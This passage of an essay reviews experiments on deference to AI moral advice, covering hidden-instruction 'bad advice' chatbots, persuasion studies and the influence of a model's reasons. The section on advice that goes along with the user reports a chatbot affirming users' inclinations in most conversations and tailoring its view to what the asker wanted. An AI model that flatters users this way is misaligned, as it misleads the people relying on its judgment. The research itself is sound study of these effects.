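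In the first experiment, 189 people read six dilemmas, each with advice, and marked what should be done on a 100-point scale running from the selfish option to the generous one. Half the people read only generous advice and half only selfish advice. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". If people defer to sources they trust, advice attributed to Shields should move them more, but if they weigh the reasons, the name shouldn't matter, because the words were the same.

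People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than those who read generous advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT (58 against 51 out of 100), but his name made no significant difference to their answers. This is weak evidence that the name had no effect, because the estimate is uncertain enough that the name could have changed the effect of the advice by about ten points in either direction.

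The second experiment tested the same idea with 490 people and a live machine. Participants first answered a dilemma and then tried a system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. It gave half of them useful advice and the other half advice that only looked useful. For example, one person in the second group asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share of a project, and it recommended interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then saw the dilemma again, with sensible advice that came from the first experiment but was presented as newly written by AdviceAI, and gave a second answer.

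Participants didn't pay less attention to a machine that had just given bad advice, such as recommending potted plants, as they should have if they were deferring on the basis of its track record. According to the reported estimates, selfish advice moved them nearly 18 points towards the selfish option whether the machine's earlier advice had been good or bad. Generous advice moved them the other way by about 6 points when the earlier advice had been good and about 11 when it had been bad, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

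People had noticed that the bad machine's advice was bad. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated it −33 after their first two questions, and they rated the good machine's advice 38. But by the end, after the bad machine gave sensible advice about the dilemma, its rating had risen to about 1. Some may have concluded that it was better at this sort of question, or that it had recovered from a fault.

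This result fits two explanations. People may have ignored the machine's record because they were judging its reasons for themselves, or they may have deferred to any answer that sounded sensible. To test these explanations, Landes and colleagues ran a third experiment, with 663 people, in which they varied the reasons. Everyone used the good version of AdviceAI and got a recommendation to sell the laptop to the higher bidder or a similarly selfish recommendation about a used car. One group got the original reasons. A second group got the recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to make it equally long. A third group got absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

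The bare recommendation still moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, although removing the reasons should remove most of the effect if people are weighing them. The difference between it and the recommendation with good reasons was not significant. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people use a rule of thumb, deferring to advice that seems good enough if nothing is obviously wrong with it. Krügel and colleagues (2026) also found, in a separate experiment with a single trolley-style dilemma, that adding a justification didn't make ChatGPT's advice more persuasive.

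### What the three experiments leave open

The conclusion about deference is plausible, but the third experiment supports it less firmly than it seems to. The reported averages imply that advice with good reasons moved people about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. The 3-point gap could be chance, but the reasons may also have had some effect, and the data don't rule out a somewhat larger one.

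The bare recommendation may also have prompted people to think. Anyone who reads that she could sell a laptop for $300 instead of $200 can see the argument for selling it. On Hills's account, the ability to supply the reason when given only the conclusion is part of moral understanding. A person who did this would be weighing reasons, even though the machine had offered none. To measure how often this happened, the researchers would have needed another group who reread the dilemma without any recommendation.

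Participants' own accounts did little to explain their answers. Most said that AdviceAI had not affected them, and they tended to deny that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change. Those who had read good reasons also reported more rethinking than those who had read none, though their answers had not moved significantly further. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue, without new data, that people take a chatbot's displayed reasoning as a sign that it understands, which encourages them to defer. The third experiment partly fits this suggestion, since reasons improved people's opinion of AdviceAI but did not clearly make it more persuasive.

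None of the experiments tested how people respond when a machine that has just given bad advice makes a recommendation without reasons. If such a machine told people to sell the laptop and they changed their views as much as everyone else, that would be strong evidence that they were deferring without regard to reliability. If their views didn't change, it would seem more likely that people in the second experiment were weighing reasons.

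### Advice that goes along with the user

Landes and colleagues chose which side the machine would take, but in ordinary use people tell a chatbot what they are inclined to do, and it may simply agree. Maier, Wong and colleagues studied conversations of this kind with real money at stake in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). They entered participants in a £97 lottery and asked them to decide how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some got no advice. The analysis covered 572 people, including the human advisors.

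People rated the machine as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors. It also wrote about eight times as many words. But people's donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after talking to the machine, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

The conversations help to explain this. The machine affirmed the person's inclination in 87% of conversations, and human advisors did so in 47%. Both almost never challenged the person outright. When Maier and colleagues asked the machine directly how to divide the prize, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisors' £36.

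These donations don't show that people ignore machines when money is involved, because advice that agrees with you gives you no reason to change. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues (2024) in which advice promoting dishonesty, whether from a machine or a person, made people more dishonest when they had a financial incentive. The donations also raise a problem for Eleanor if she wants to treat a chatbot as an authority. She would need to know its view, but the model's answer about the £97 depended heavily on whether the person asking wanted to keep the money.

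People don't always prefer an advisor that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire about values to build three artificial advisors for each of 121 people in Britain and America. Take someone who cares more about those close to her than about achievement, and who must choose between a promotion and more time with her children. One advisor told her to choose the time with her children because they need her. The second gave the same advice, but its reason was that she would be free for a bigger job later. The third told her to take the promotion because the money would help her care for her children.

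When asked which advisor they would want to consult about a similar decision, people chose the third kind 40% of the time, the one that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. The preference for the third kind disappeared when people had to choose an advisor for new tasks without seeing its answers first. People also became less willing to use any of the advisors as the machine got more control. They refused all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult it, 27% when it would draft a message for them, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

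This suggests that people care about an advisor's reasons when they decide whom to ask, even if those reasons matter less to whether the advice influences them. But the study is limited as evidence about deference because Park and colleagues measured which advisor people picked, not what they came to believe. They also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some people who seemed to pick an advisor they disagreed with may have already agreed with that advisor's decision.

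### Persuasion and the test of reflection

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan, 56 students and 74 people over 64, about two trolley cases. Each person then watched a recording of GPT-4o producing arguments against their answer, read the arguments aloud, and answered again. In the switch case, 32% reversed their judgment, and in the footbridge case, 37% did. People who had found the question difficult were more likely to reverse, which is reasonable, since they had less reason to rely on their first answer. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. The experiment didn't compare GPT-4o with a human making the same arguments, and some people may have changed their answers because they thought they were expected to.

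The largest study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compares machines with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4o. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, chatted by text with a person or machine trying to persuade them of it, and rated it again. The 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved people by 8.3 points out of 100 compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The machines moved people by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, machines were also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Donations in the lottery study may therefore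 have been flat because the machine was told only that someone would ask for advice, and was not told to raise money.

The machines' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a machine to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it.

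Among people who began by opposing a statement, 48% supported it after talking to a machine, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. This supports a worry about the reflection justification, which is that a belief's survival is poor evidence of its truth when a persuasive chatbot takes part in the reflection. Whether one of Eleanor's beliefs survived such a conversation would depend partly on which side the chatbot happened to take. However, these were policy questions, and people may hold on to moral convictions more firmly.

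If Eleanor learns true things from the machine about how farmers keep pigs, her new view may well be better than her old one. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved, not whether they moved towards the truth. A persuader can also mislead with true facts by leaving out those that favour the other side. And nobody can check 300 words of claims during a chat, so even people who feel that they are weighing reasons are taking many of the facts on trust. This is impure deference, and a moral conclusion based on it is only as good as the facts and the machine's selection of them.

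Waiting to see whether a belief lasts may not solve the problem. Landes and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later. ChatGPT was arguing for the truth, so the experiment didn't test whether false beliefs acquired in this way fade faster. Landes and colleagues don't know how long the effects they found would last, though they suspect not very long.

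### How people defer and whether they should

Landes and colleagues call deference to machines on moral questions irresponsible. They base this claim on philosophical arguments about understanding, authenticity and moral growth, and no result on their 100-point scale could confirm or refute it. Their experiments also don't show whether the woman should sell the laptop to her uncle. If she should, the generous advice improved people's judgments and the selfish advice made them worse, however people came to accept the advice.

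The experiments can show whether people meet a philosopher's condition for deferring. The truth justification requires people to judge conscientiously that the advisor is more likely to be right than they are, and a track record is one of the few things that could support that judgment about a machine. People who saw AdviceAI fail and then took its word anyway did not meet this condition. But if its reasons persuaded them, they weren't deferring and didn't need to meet it. Either way, these results don't count against someone who carefully checks a system's record before relying on it.

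Much of the evidence also concerns outdated models. The moral Turing test and the comparison by Meincke and colleagues used GPT-4, while Landes, Dillion, Tamura and their colleagues used GPT-4o. Maier and colleagues used a more recent model, as did Hackenburg and colleagues in some of their conversations. The older ratings are therefore weak evidence of how good people would find today's advice. The finding that people accept whatever seems good enough may still hold for newer models, because it is about people. If it does, it will matter more as models improve, because obviously absurd answers, which give people one reason to stop and think, will become rarer.
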